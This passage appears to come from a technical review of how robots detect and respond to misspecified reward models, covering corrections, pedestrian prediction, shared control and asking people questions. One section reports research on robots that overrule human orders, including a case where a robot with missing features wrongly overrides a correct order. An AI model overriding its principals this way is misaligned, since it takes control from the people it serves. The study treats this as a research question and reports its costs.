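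This happens because at β = 0 every route has the same probability under every θ, so the likelihood cancels out of Bayes' rule and the posterior for θ equals the prior. A robot that becomes certain of β = 0 therefore ignores the input without needing a separate rule to do so.

The robot finds the most probable β for each θ and flags a misfit if all of these values are below a threshold ε. The values are comparable only because every θ has the same length, here 1. Otherwise, a θ with large entries would get a low β even if it fitted perfectly. The size of β still has no universal meaning, so the paper suggests choosing ε with the help of a few simulated trajectories.

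These experiments leave open what the robot should do once β is low. A robot carrying an object with a person could stop and ask. A robot that gets occasional corrections could discard those it cannot explain. A planner could also multiply the cost under each θ by its β, which would give priority to the parts of the task where confidence is highest.

It is impossible to sum over every path a robot arm could take, so the experiments used a rough approximation. The robot considered 19 weightings of the three features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. It compared each demonstration with 1,500 alternative trajectories, which a planning program had produced by optimising for random weightings of the features. Random behaviour therefore meant a random choice among paths that were each optimised for some weighting of those features. Bobu and colleagues concede that this sampling method has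 no theoretical justification, though they found that it worked well in practice.

Two simulated demonstrations were each optimal for their purpose. When the purpose was to keep the cup near the table, the robot gave the correct weighting a high probability at the highest β. When the purpose was to keep the cup away from the person's body, the posterior spread almost evenly over all 19 weightings at the lowest values of β. Distance from the body was not among the robot's three features, so β was low because the robot's hypotheses left out the demonstrator's purpose. Other methods fit β as a trait of the person, but situational confidence can be high for one input and low for the next from the same person.

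### Demonstrations from twelve people

Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm with seven joints as it carried a cup of coffee from an upper shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The team ran the inference afterwards, using the same three features in each of four scenarios.

In one scenario, participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop, a goal the robot could represent. From 10 of the 12 demonstrations, the robot inferred the correct weighting with high confidence. The other two came too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all 12, it still found the correct weighting, but the most probable β was only about 1, compared with 100 for a good demonstration on its own. Because a single β had to account for all the participants, the two poor demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence in the whole set.

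In another scenario, the participants had to keep the cup away from their own bodies. No weighting of the three features can represent this goal, so the robot's posterior concentrated on low values of β for every weighting. Combining all 12 demonstrations strengthened this result.

The researchers then gave the same instruction from a different starting position, and the method partly failed. Some participants chose paths that happened to avoid the laptop as well as their bodies. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop. Others took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, which led to low confidence. With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence was low overall, but somewhat higher for the laptop weighting than for the rest.

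A robot in someone's home may get only one demonstration, and if that demonstration is misleading, the robot has no sign of a problem. The error may also do no harm at first. A robot that avoids the laptop will keep clear of the person until somebody moves the laptop.

In the last scenario, the robot made the opposite mistake. Participants had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for this, the sum of the distances to the table at every point on the path. The best path by that measure drops straight down and then runs just above the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead, which the robot treated as noise, and a single demonstration did not clearly favour any weighting. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot did identify the table weighting, with reasonably high β.

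Bobu and colleagues describe this as a feature that is hard to demonstrate, and count the combined result as a success. But the participants may have had a different idea of what "close to the table" means. A robot that optimised the table weighting would move the cup down to the tabletop at once, and most participants did not do that. If they did have a different idea, the low confidence was justified, and the additional demonstrations hid a real disagreement.

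All of these results come from inspecting the posteriors. The study doesn't report how often a chosen threshold would miss a misfit or raise a false alarm, so it gives little idea of how often a robot that stopped to ask would be right to do so.

### Measuring the wasted effort in a push

A robot has time to analyse a demonstration, but it must respond almost immediately when someone pushes its arm in the middle of a task. Checking every combination of θ and β is too slow for this, so Bobu and colleagues first estimate β from how efficiently the person pushed.

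The model represents a push as a vector u of torques (turning forces), one per joint, and its effort is ‖u‖², the sum of the squared torques. The robot predicts the trajectory the person has in mind by smoothly bending its planned path in the direction of the push. The model assumes the person minimises the cost of this new trajectory plus λ‖u‖², where λ is the weight they give to effort.

The derivation assumes that people decide in two steps. They first choose the feature values they want, such as a certain distance from the table, and then choose a push that achieves them. All pushes that achieve the same feature values have the same trajectory cost, so this cost appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the Boltzmann model and cancels out. Only the effort remains:

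P(u | features, β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖v‖²) dv, where v runs over all pushes that achieve the same features

The weights θ have disappeared, so the robot can estimate β without knowing them. The integral is still difficult, and Bobu and colleagues replace it with the integral of a bell curve centred on u\*, the push that achieves the same features with the least effort. For a push with k components, that integral is proportional to exp(−βλ‖u\*‖²) · β^(−k/2). Taking logarithms gives

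log P = −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) + (k/2) · log β + a constant

The best estimate of β is the value at which this expression peaks. Its derivative with respect to β is −λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) + k/(2β), and setting that to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

The arm has seven joints, so k = 7. With λ = 1, a person who uses 0.5 more effort than necessary gets β̂ = 7 / (2 × 0.5) = 7. If the excess is 7, β̂ is 7 / (2 × 7) = 0.5. Under this model, a person with a given β has an average excess of k/(2βλ), so β̂ is the value of β for which the average excess equals the excess the robot observed.

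Suppose the robot's only feature is the distance to the table. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes the arm straight down, which reduces that distance with close to the least possible effort, so β̂ is high. Someone who wants the cup upright twists the wrist, which may also lower the arm a little. A light downward push would have lowered it by the same amount with the least effort, so nearly all the effort of the twist is counted as wasted, and β̂ is low.

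However, the formula depends on the amount of wasted effort, not its share of the total. If someone twists the wrist so gently that the total effort is only 0.5, the waste cannot exceed 0.5 and β̂ is at least 7, as high as for a strong, well-aimed push. Such a light twist barely changes the features, which limits what the robot can wrongly learn from it.

The idea that people trade precision against effort had no direct empirical support until *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it. Sixty people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and could push it whenever they thought it was about to make a mistake. Each person watched 64 attempts. Without corrections, the robot would have succeeded in 25% or 75% of them, depending on the group. The participants believed that the robot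 was learning from them, although it was following fixed plans.

More precise corrections did take more physical effort, as the assumption requires. But with the incompetent robot, this link was significantly weaker when the arm exaggerated its movements to reveal its target than when it took short, efficient paths (p = 0.0075). A robot that learned typical β̂ values under one style of movement might therefore misread people when the style changes. The study also did not test the derivation's narrower assumption that people choose the push that takes the least effort to produce the feature values they want.

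Wang and colleagues also found errors that β̂ cannot detect. People tended to withhold corrections that the incompetent robot needed and to give the competent robot corrections it did not need, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. The robot cannot compute β̂ for a correction that a person never gives, and an unnecessary correction can still be efficient, in which case the robot will learn from it with confidence.

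### How confidence scales the learning

The robot then has to decide how much to learn from a push with a given β̂. Bobu and colleagues introduce a variable E, which is 1 if the robot's features can explain the correction and 0 if they cannot. They used earlier corrections whose purpose they knew to work out how often each value of β̂ occurs in each case. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that E = 1 for a new push. Because people often disturb several features by accident, the robot does this separately for each feature.

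The update rule is

new θ = θ − α · w · (change in features)

where α is the learning rate, the change is the difference between the features of the bent path and those of the original plan, and w is a number between 0 and 1. The usual rule for learning from corrections has w = 1. Here w is

w = P(E = 1 | β̂) · L₁ / (P(E = 1 | β̂) · L₁ + P(E = 0 | β̂) · L₀)

L₁ is the likelihood of the change in features if the person was trying to reduce a cost the robot can represent, and L₀ is the likelihood of the same change if it was a random by-product of some other aim.

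Suppose a β̂ of 0.5 is nine times as common among unexplained corrections as among explained ones. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, the probability that E = 1 is 0.1. If L₁ and L₀ are also equal, w is 0.1 too. With a learning rate of 1, a push that reduces the distance to the table by 0.4 raises the weight on that feature by 0.04, compared with 0.4 under the usual rule.

The choice of λ doesn't matter much, because it rescales every β̂ by the same factor, including those in the calibration data. The assumed spread of the random by-products matters more. If the designer makes the spread extremely wide or extremely narrow, L₀ approaches zero, w approaches 1, and the robot learns from everything. Bobu and colleagues had no automatic method for choosing the spread, so they had to tune it by hand with the calibration data.

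### Corrections from people

The calibration data came from a second group of 12 people. Bobu and colleagues asked them to change one thing about how the arm carried a cup: its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. Each person pushed the arm once per run, and the robot didn't learn during the session. The researchers then computed what β̂ would have been if the robot had known only some of the features.

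This design lets the same push count as explained in one analysis and unexplained in another, so differences between people cannot account for the result. The values of β̂ were close to zero when the robot lacked the relevant feature and significantly higher on average when it had the feature (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017). With the feature, the values varied widely because some people pushed much more efficiently than others. The unexplained pushes still changed the robot's known features noticeably, so a robot that treated every push as reliable would have learned something false from them.

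The averages can differ significantly even if β̂ sorts individual pushes poorly. The 521 in the statistic reflects the number of β̂ values, which all came from 12 people.

In the main experiment, another 12 people corrected a robot that was learning as they pushed. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. In two tasks, the robot carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant worked with both a robot that estimated β and one that kept it fixed, without knowing how either worked. They all saw the desired trajectory beforehand, so that they would teach the same thing.

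The researchers measured regret as the difference between the features of the desired trajectory and those of the robot's actual one. Regret was significantly lower for the robot that estimated β when the relevant feature was missing (p = 0.001), with no detectable difference when the feature was present (p = 0.9991). They also measured how far θ travelled during learning, since θ travels farther when the robot keeps revising its estimate. This distance was significantly shorter with estimated β when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025), but not when it was present (p = 0.16).

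In one of the paper's illustrations, a person tries to set the cup upright while the robot represents only distance to the table. With fixed β, the robot interprets each push as a correction to that distance, and its path starts to oscillate. With estimated β, the robot changes very little and its path stays smooth. It still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright, because it has no feature for the cup's orientation.

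The survey results are consistent with this. Participants rated the robot with estimated β significantly better on unintended learning (p = 0.0046), which covered statements such as "I had to undo corrections that I gave the robot." They did not rate it significantly higher on accomplishing the task (p = 0.35) or on understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46). Bobu and colleagues take the last two results as support for their prediction that the robots would feel the same when the feature was present. This overstates the evidence, because the reported tests do not separate the tasks with the feature from those without it, and ratings from 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

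*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to replicating the work of Bobu and colleagues, although Bajcsy is an author of both papers. It uses their method as a baseline for its own, which trains a neural network in advance to adjust the robot's learning rule so that imperfect pushes still move its reward estimate towards the right one. Twelve people taught a different robot arm to carry a cup past a pitcher of water. The robot had all the relevant features, so the study tested how much the baseline's caution impairs learning when no features are missing.

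Regret was significantly higher with the older method than with StROL, and people spent longer correcting the robot. Sometimes a person kept pushing for a long time without much improvement, and sometimes they gave up after a few attempts. Mehta and colleagues warn that a robot that ignores poorly explained input may learn nothing from a very noisy person. Their comparison does not isolate this effect, however, because StROL's training had already covered two of the three tasks. In simulations where that advance knowledge was wrong, StROL was not detectably better than the method of Bobu and colleagues (p = 0.31).

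### Noise and misfit

The robot can't tell from low confidence alone why an input fits badly. Suppose one person wants the cup lower but has an awkward grip and wastes 7 units of effort. Another wants the cup upright, which the robot can't represent, and also wastes 7 units. The robot estimates β̂ = 0.5 for both and mostly disregards both inputs. It is right to disregard the person who wants the cup upright, but it could have learned from the one with the awkward grip.

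Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing reward from a failure of the Boltzmann model. If people systematically push the robot in a way the model doesn't predict, β will be low even when the robot's reward includes every feature they care about.

Repeated input could help distinguish a clumsy person from one with an aim the robot doesn't represent. The clumsy person's errors tend to vary from one push to the next, whereas the other person will keep pushing in much the same direction. Estimating a single β loses this information because β measures how much effort the person wasted but not the direction of the pushes.

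The distinction matters more if the robot's response to low confidence takes up the person's time. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature when its confidence estimate, β̂, is below a threshold. Earlier robots could only skip the update or stop. If the alarm is false, the person has to teach the robot something it already represents.

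Two projects from 2026 try to detect a different problem, in which the robot has the right features but the demonstrations provide too little information about some of them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* examines how much each feature's value varies across repeated demonstrations. If people consistently care about a feature, its value should vary little, so wide variation suggests they neglected it or found it hard to control. *Asking Smarter Questions* takes a list of neglected features and directs the robot's questions towards them. It assumes the robot already has a set of candidate features, so it does not address features that nobody listed.

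### Whether more varied input helps

Bobu and colleagues call it a fundamental problem that rich hypothesis spaces hide misfit, and say the robot therefore needs more, and more varied, input. Each demonstration may fit some hypothesis, but a single wrong hypothesis is less likely to fit them all as they accumulate. In a small example from their own experiment, the laptop weighting explained the input from some of the participants who were protecting their bodies, but not from those who took the shorter path.

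More input does not help a learner that allows every possible reward, because some reward will fit almost anyone perfectly. For a learner with a restricted list of rewards, variety matters more than quantity. If everyone had started from a position where avoiding their body meant avoiding the laptop, a thousand demonstrations would have supported the wrong weighting as firmly as one. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) studied this kind of ambiguity with a cup next to a laptop. The robot had to learn to avoid the laptop but not the cup. It learned from traces, which are short examples that begin where a feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, and end where it is weak.

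When the traces consisted of movements of the robot, none of the four models Ngui and colleagues tested learned that the laptop was the relevant object. All of them assigned a high cost to the area where both objects had originally stood. The researchers then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop away, so that only the laptop could explain the difference. One model, which receives the position of each object relative to the robot's hand, then learned a feature close to the correct one. Two others assigned a high cost to too wide an area, and the fourth, an older method, failed to connect the feature with the laptop. The researchers produced all the traces themselves and have yet to study when people would choose to move an object instead of the robot.

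## Experiments on predicting people and handing back control

A robot that learns from corrections can disregard a push it cannot explain, but a drone crossing a room has to avoid a person walking there even when its model predicts them badly. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) developed a planner for this situation in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. This pedestrian work gave Bobu and colleagues the idea of treating β as a measure of confidence.

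### Predictions that spread when the model fails

In the drone's human model, people walk to a known destination by the most direct route, with Boltzmann noise. A step is less likely the greater the sum of its length and the distance that remains afterwards. The predicted positions form a narrow band leading to the destination when β is high and spread out in all directions when β is low.

The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever it observes a step. If the person walks around a coffee spill that is missing from the drone's map, those steps are improbable at high β, so the lower values gain probability and the drone's predictions spread out. When there are several possible destinations, the drone can infer the destination and β together.

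People can change their behaviour suddenly, so the drone also lets old evidence fade by moving its probabilities slightly towards an even split between observations. Suppose, for example, that β has only two possible values. Each ordinary step is three times as likely under the high value, and each step of a detour is 100 times as likely under the low one. Without fading, 20 ordinary steps turn even odds into about 3.5 billion to 1 for the high value, and it takes five detour steps to reverse this. If the drone instead replaces 2% of its belief with an even split after every step, the probability of the high value never exceeds 99%, and one detour step brings it below half.

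For each point on a candidate route, the planner then adds up the predicted probability that the person will be close enough for a collision at that moment. It rejects any point where the total exceeds 1%, and it replans as the predictions change.

### What the 1% limit depends on

A real drone never follows its planned route exactly. Fisac and colleagues use an existing method, FaSTrack, to calculate in advance how far the drone could stray from its route, given its physics and a limit on disturbances such as wind. The planner treats the drone as if it filled this whole margin. The margin is a worst-case bound and doesn't depend on the human model.

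The 1% limit depends on the human model because it applies to predicted probabilities. Lowering β makes the predictions less certain but doesn't correct the model. At β = 0, the model assumes the person wanders at random, but someone with an unknown destination may walk straight to it. After ten equal steps, that person is ten steps from the start, while a random walker is typically only about three. Even the widest predictions can therefore underestimate how soon someone will reach a distant spot.

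The planner also underestimates the risk of a whole flight, because it counts only the single riskiest moment. If ten moments each carry a 0.9% risk, the total could be as high as 9%, yet the planner would accept the route. Fisac and colleagues concede that this approximation "will err on the side of optimism". They expect replanning to compensate, since the drone can change course when the estimated risk rises.

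### Comparison with a fixed β

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared estimating β with fixing it at 0.05 or 10, and measured the smallest distance between drone and person and the time the drone took to reach its goal.

When people walked straight to a destination the drone knew, all three versions performed similarly. When people had to avoid a spill the drone didn't know about, the version with estimated β almost always kept a safe distance. The two versions with fixed β came closer to the person and took longer. In a third setting, people visited two known destinations and then an unknown one. All three versions kept similar distances from the person, but the one with estimated β was several seconds faster than either fixed version.

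The drone with a permanently low β should have been the most cautious, yet it came closer to people. This may be because a very diffuse prediction puts little probability in any one place. The room was 3.66 metres square, and the drone had to stay out of a 30-centimetre square around the person. A uniform prediction puts only 0.7% of its probability in a square of that size, which is below the limit until the planner adds the margin for tracking errors. If this is right, spreading out the predictions does not always make the drone more cautious.

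The two fixed values were deliberately extreme, so the comparison does not show that estimating β is better than choosing one sensible value in advance. The recorded walkers also could not react to the drone, which suits a model that assumes people ignore it. The team also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration, and Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018) followed with two robots and two people in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*.

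### Later versions for cars and crowds

The same idea works with a predictor that has no explicit reward. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies it to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how nearby cars will steer and accelerate. The method divides the variance of the network's predictions by β, which is 1 when the network predicts well and falls towards a small minimum when it predicts poorly.

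They tested this on two recorded traffic scenes that they expected the network to predict poorly. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane while a simulated autonomous car approached at 21 metres per second. With β, the car detected a possible collision 52 metres before the stop line and stopped gently. Without β, it detected the danger at 10 metres and crashed, because full braking required 22 metres. In the other scene, a driver ignored a stop sign. The car reacted at 48 metres with β and avoided a crash, but without β it reacted at 6 metres and crashed. However, Nakamura and Bansal had tuned the minimum β by hand to be safe in these two scenes, and they did not measure how often this minimum would make a car brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

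Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, made the pedestrian predictions fast enough for a wheeled robot to move among up to five people. The robot had some near misses, which they attribute to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between people's behavior and the model. They also noticed that people often adjusted their movements to the robot, whereas the original drone study assumed that people would not.

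A different approach is to measure prediction errors directly, so that the safety bound no longer depends on the human model. In *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), the robot draws a margin around pedestrians' predicted positions and adjusts it so that, over time, errors exceed the margin in no more than a chosen share of cases. The robot carries out a plan only if the plan stays outside the margin. Otherwise it checks a list of slower or turning movements, and brakes if none of them stays outside the margin.

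Guo and colleagues prove a bound on how often the robot will be too close to someone in the long run. The bound is the chosen share, plus a term that shrinks to zero, plus the share of moments when the robot overlooked a person or had no movement that passed the check. It holds whatever distribution the errors follow. But it only limits the average, so errors could still cluster when a crowd suddenly changes direction.

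### Shared control and the failure of the posterior

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot, usually with a joystick or keyboard, while the robot infers the person's goal and helps reach it. A common way to weight the person's input against the robot's is to give the robot more control as its posterior concentrates on one goal.

This works well when the true goal is on the robot's list. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) bases the weights on the entropy of the posterior, which is highest when all goals are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Twenty people used the system to pick objects from a container with a robot arm, and the robot knew all six possible goals. They took 4.4 seconds per object on average, compared with 11.2 seconds for the faster of two earlier methods.

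If the person's goal is not on the list, the posterior can still concentrate on a listed goal. The household robot, for example, assigned 95% probability to the kitchen when the person was heading for the window. With its two goals, an entropy rule would give that person's input less than 30% of the weight, and less than 3% after a second identical observation.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, demonstrated this failure and proposed an alternative, Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA). CASA represents each known intent as a cost function and estimates a separate β for each:

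β̂ = tk / (2(c + S))

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of components in an action, and c is a constant from the prior on β. S is the cost the person has wasted if this intent is the true one. It equals the cost so far, plus the cost of the best way to finish from here, minus the cost of the best complete trajectory. Dividing S by t matters because even a good operator wastes a little more with every step.

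CASA then finds the most likely intent and gives the person's input a weight of min(1, 1/β̂), with the rest going to the robot's own action for that intent. If k and c are both 7, someone who has steered perfectly for ten steps gets β̂ = 70/14 = 5 and keeps 20% of the control. Someone who has incurred 63 units more cost than necessary over those steps gets β̂ = 70/140 = 0.5 and keeps full control. The constant c prevents the robot from taking over too early. Here, even a perfect operator has full control for the first two steps.

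In the test of an unknown goal, a simulated arm followed the best path to a red target, but the robot's known goals were only a green and a purple target. The robot's belief in one of these goals quickly rose to 1, so a rule that gave it control in proportion to this belief would have left the person with none. Zurek and colleagues point out that any rule based only on the posterior has the same problem, since the posterior is wrong. Under CASA, the person would have kept full control because β̂ stayed low for both known goals.

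### The user study

Eleven people, most with technical backgrounds, then controlled the simulated arm from a keyboard, because the pandemic ruled out tests with a real one. They moved it to a known goal and to an unknown one, and poured from a cup at an unknown place. Each person worked under three conditions: no assistance, CASA, and an older method that gives the robot more control as the arm nears the predicted goal. The researchers compared CASA with this distance-based method because it works better with unknown goals than methods based on the posterior.

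They measured error as the squared difference from a trajectory that participants had seen beforehand, smoothness as the sum of squared velocities (lower is smoother), and effort as the number of key presses. In the results below, "no worse" means that a statistical test ruled out CASA being worse by more than the margin shown.

| Task | CASA compared with | Error | Smoothness | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
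| Known goal | No assistance | Lower (p = 0.0013) | – | Lower (p < 0.0001) |
| Known goal | Distance rule | No worse (0.26) | No worse (0.025) | No worse (0.065) |
| Both unknown tasks, before learning | Distance rule | Lower (p = 0.005) | No overall effect found | Lower (p = 0.0005) |
| Unknown goal, before learning | No assistance | No worse (1.4) | No worse (0.02) | No worse (0.035) |
| Pouring, before learning | No assistance | No worse (4.5) | No worse (0.09) | No worse (0.03) |

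On the unknown goal alone, movements were significantly smoother with CASA than with the distance rule (p = 0.0032). But a smooth trajectory is poor evidence that assistance is working, because in the pouring task the distance rule produced smoother movements than CASA did only by pulling people to the wrong place and keeping them from pouring.

CASA treats a low β̂ for every known intent as a sign that the person is doing something new. In the study, participants then gave five demonstrations of each unknown task. The robot used IRL to learn a new neural-network cost function from these demonstrations and added it to its list of known intents. Afterwards, participants needed significantly less effort with CASA than without assistance (p < 0.0001). Their movements were also smoother (p = 0.0054), but this gain came from the pouring task, and only effort improved for the simple goal.

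A newer system, described in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is designed to include the right goal on the list from the start. A language model proposes goals that suit the scene and revises them as the person works. If the person's input points away from the robot's intended motion for every proposed goal, the robot returns full control. This test is lenient, because the robot keeps assisting even when the input is 80 degrees from the closest of these motions. But the robot's action never gets more than 10% of the weight, so the person can easily override a mistake.

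Twelve people tried this system, and 11 preferred it to direct control and to two recent alternatives. Participants complained that one alternative often resisted them and that the other "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". With this system, success rates and completion times were similar to those with direct control, but people spent less time steering.

### When a robot may overrule an order

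*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can ignore a person's orders, whereas in shared autonomy the robot modifies what the person does. At each step, the person orders one of several actions. The robot infers the reward from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best under its estimate, even if that differs from the latest order.

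The autonomy advantage is the extra reward a robot is expected to earn compared with always obeying. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, a robot that acts on the posterior average of the reward has a positive advantage. It gains nothing when it obeys, so the whole advantage comes from the orders it overrules. As it learns, it comes closer to following an order only if the order is optimal.

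A wrong β changes what some robots do, but not all. Suppose a robot initially assigns a 90% probability to route A being better for the person than route B by 1, and a 10% probability to B being better by 1. The person orders B. If the robot assumes β = 5, its probability that B is better rises to 94%, and it obeys. If it assumes β = 0.5, the probability rises to only 15%, and it takes route A. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate has no prior to weigh against the order, so a wrong β rescales its reward without changing its actions.

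A wrong set of features is more serious. Suppose a robot can take corridors of 10, 20 or 30 metres, and length is the only feature it represents. The person orders it to take the 20-metre corridor because the other two have wet floors. A negative weight on length makes the 10-metre corridor best, and a positive weight makes the 30-metre corridor best. Since no weight makes the 20-metre corridor the single best choice, the robot treats the order as a mistake and overrules it.

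In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of these features obeyed less than they should have. Their autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning they would have done better by always obeying. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but their advantage stayed positive and eventually reached the maximum. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward too many features rather than too few.

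They also propose a test for missing features. The robot first obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulations. It finds the maximum likelihood reward for each order separately, with a cap on the size of the weights, and checks whether the order is optimal under that reward. If the robot has the right features, some reward should explain almost any single order. If the share of orders that pass is clearly below 1, the robot keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise it begins to act on its own estimate. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

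The test can detect a wrong model only from orders that no reward in the hypothesis space can explain. If there are only two options and they differ in at least one feature, each is optimal under some weighting, so every order passes, whatever the hypothesis space is missing. False alarms are also possible, since a careless person might order the middle corridor by accident.

### What each kind of caution costs

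A robot that moves around people usually slows down when it has low confidence in its model of them. The drone in Fisac and colleagues' tests was slowed only a little, because it regained confidence once the person became predictable again. The slowdown gets worse with more people. Lu and colleagues' robot was too cautious because its predictions for several people covered most of the free floor, so they had to add a rule that someone who is standing still will not suddenly move fast.

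When a robot arm hands back control, the person loses its assistance. This mattered little in Zurek and colleagues' study, because participants could do the tasks without help. It could matter much more for someone who relies on the robot because their hands are unsteady. CASA, like the method for corrections, can mistake clumsiness for an unknown aim, as Zurek and colleagues acknowledge, and that person would then lose help when they need it most. Wrong assistance is also a problem, because people can't see what the robot has inferred and, as *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out, may not notice a wrong inference until the robot has moved well off course.

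A robot that always obeys gives up the chance to correct the person's mistakes. In Milli and colleagues' model, this loss is eventually largest for the people who make the most mistakes, although the robot also takes longest to learn what they want. Their robot decides only once, after the early orders, whether to trust its features, so if it wrongly distrusts them, it stays obedient permanently. The drone and CASA keep re-estimating β and can recover from such an error within the same task.

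## Experiments on repairing the reward model by asking the person

A robot that ignores an unexplained push or hands back control does less harm, but its reward model stays wrong. To repair the model, the robot needs new information from the person. CASA, for example, learned an unfamiliar task from five new demonstrations. Newer methods try to identify the feature causing the trouble and ask about it.

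A reward model may need repair for two reasons. The robot's list of features may include one that was poorly taught, as when someone concentrates so hard on keeping a coffee cup upright that they pass the laptop at a different distance each time. Or a feature may be missing from the list, in which case more demonstrations cannot teach the robot how much weight to give it.

### Finding neglected features from their spread

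Merker, Walker and Bobu tackled the first problem in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May 2026. To measure how consistently the person controlled each feature, the robot adds it up along each of the n demonstrations and computes the variance of the totals:

σ² = Σ (φ(ξⱼ) − φ̄)² / (n − 1), where the sum runs over the demonstrations ξⱼ and φ̄ is their average

A feature's variance is hard to interpret by itself, because features have different scales and some vary more than others whatever the person does. The researchers therefore simulated Boltzmann demonstrators that optimised every possible subset of the features and ignored the rest. This gave them two reference distributions of each feature's variance, one for when the demonstrator optimises the feature and one for when it ignores the feature.

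The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compare every possible set H of neglected features:

P(H | variances) ∝ P(H) × Π P(σᵢ² | feature i neglected or optimised, according to H)

Suppose the list contains only tilt and distance to the laptop, and all four possible sets of neglected features are equally likely beforehand. The observed variance in laptop distance is 8 times as likely if the person neglected that distance, and the observed variance in tilt is 4 times as likely if they controlled tilt. The relative weights are then 32 for neglecting only the laptop, 8 for neglecting both, 4 for neglecting neither and 1 for neglecting only the tilt. The robot picks the set containing only the laptop, which has a probability of 32/45, or 71%.

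Wide variation can also mean that the person doesn't care about the laptop, and the robot can't tell from the demonstrations which explanation is right. So it tells the person it is uncertain how to handle the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

When it combines the old and new demonstrations, the robot gives each feature its own β:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(ξ))

The neglected features get a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and the other features get the reverse. With a β near zero for the laptop, the original demonstrations barely affect the laptop's weight, so the robot does not take the person's inattention to the laptop as evidence that they don't care about it.

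### Tests of the detector and the explanation

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee, and the reward depended on the cup's tilt and its distances from a laptop, a person and the table. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more on the features the robot asked about. Whichever single feature the demonstrator had ignored, the robot with the detector recovered more reward than robots that asked about random features, and nearly as much as a robot that knew which feature to ask about. When the demonstrator ignored two features, the size of the advantage depended on which two. The test favoured the detector, because the demonstrators followed the same model that had produced the reference distributions.

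Twelve people then guided a real robot arm under three conditions. In the first, the robot asked for demonstrations without comment; in the second, it first showed how it would currently move; in the third, it named the neglected feature. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two features in every condition. The robot combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations, and the researchers measured the change in reward on a scale from 0 (the worst available behaviour) to 1 (the best).

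Reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only collected more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it showed its planned movement first (p < 0.001 for both comparisons with naming the feature). The robot always named the right feature, so these figures leave out any errors the detector would make.

The gain is small, and much of it seems to come from the separate values of β. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered reward by 0.017, about as much as those in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the separate values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Merker and colleagues argue that this weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot lacks information about what the person was attending to. That is true of the new demonstrations, but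 the detector has already identified what the old ones neglected, so a robot could discount those without explaining anything.

The explanations changed people's behaviour, though partly in an unintended way. Some people took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and came closer to it than before. Others moved as far away as they could. In the task about distance to a person, the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.022 without the explanation to 0.099 with it, while the average hardly changed. If a robot pooled demonstrations from several people, its detector could classify this disagreement as neglect.

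### Turning the diagnosis into better questions

In October 2026 the same researchers published *Asking Smarter Questions*, in which the robot shows two trajectories and asks which one the person prefers. Robots commonly choose such questions by expected information gain, meaning how much the answer should reduce their uncertainty about the reward weights. This works badly if poor demonstrations have made the robot confident of something false. Suppose it estimates the reward weight for the laptop at 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, when the true weight is 0.6. Questions about the laptop then have low expected information gain, and the person's first answers go towards correcting the estimate.

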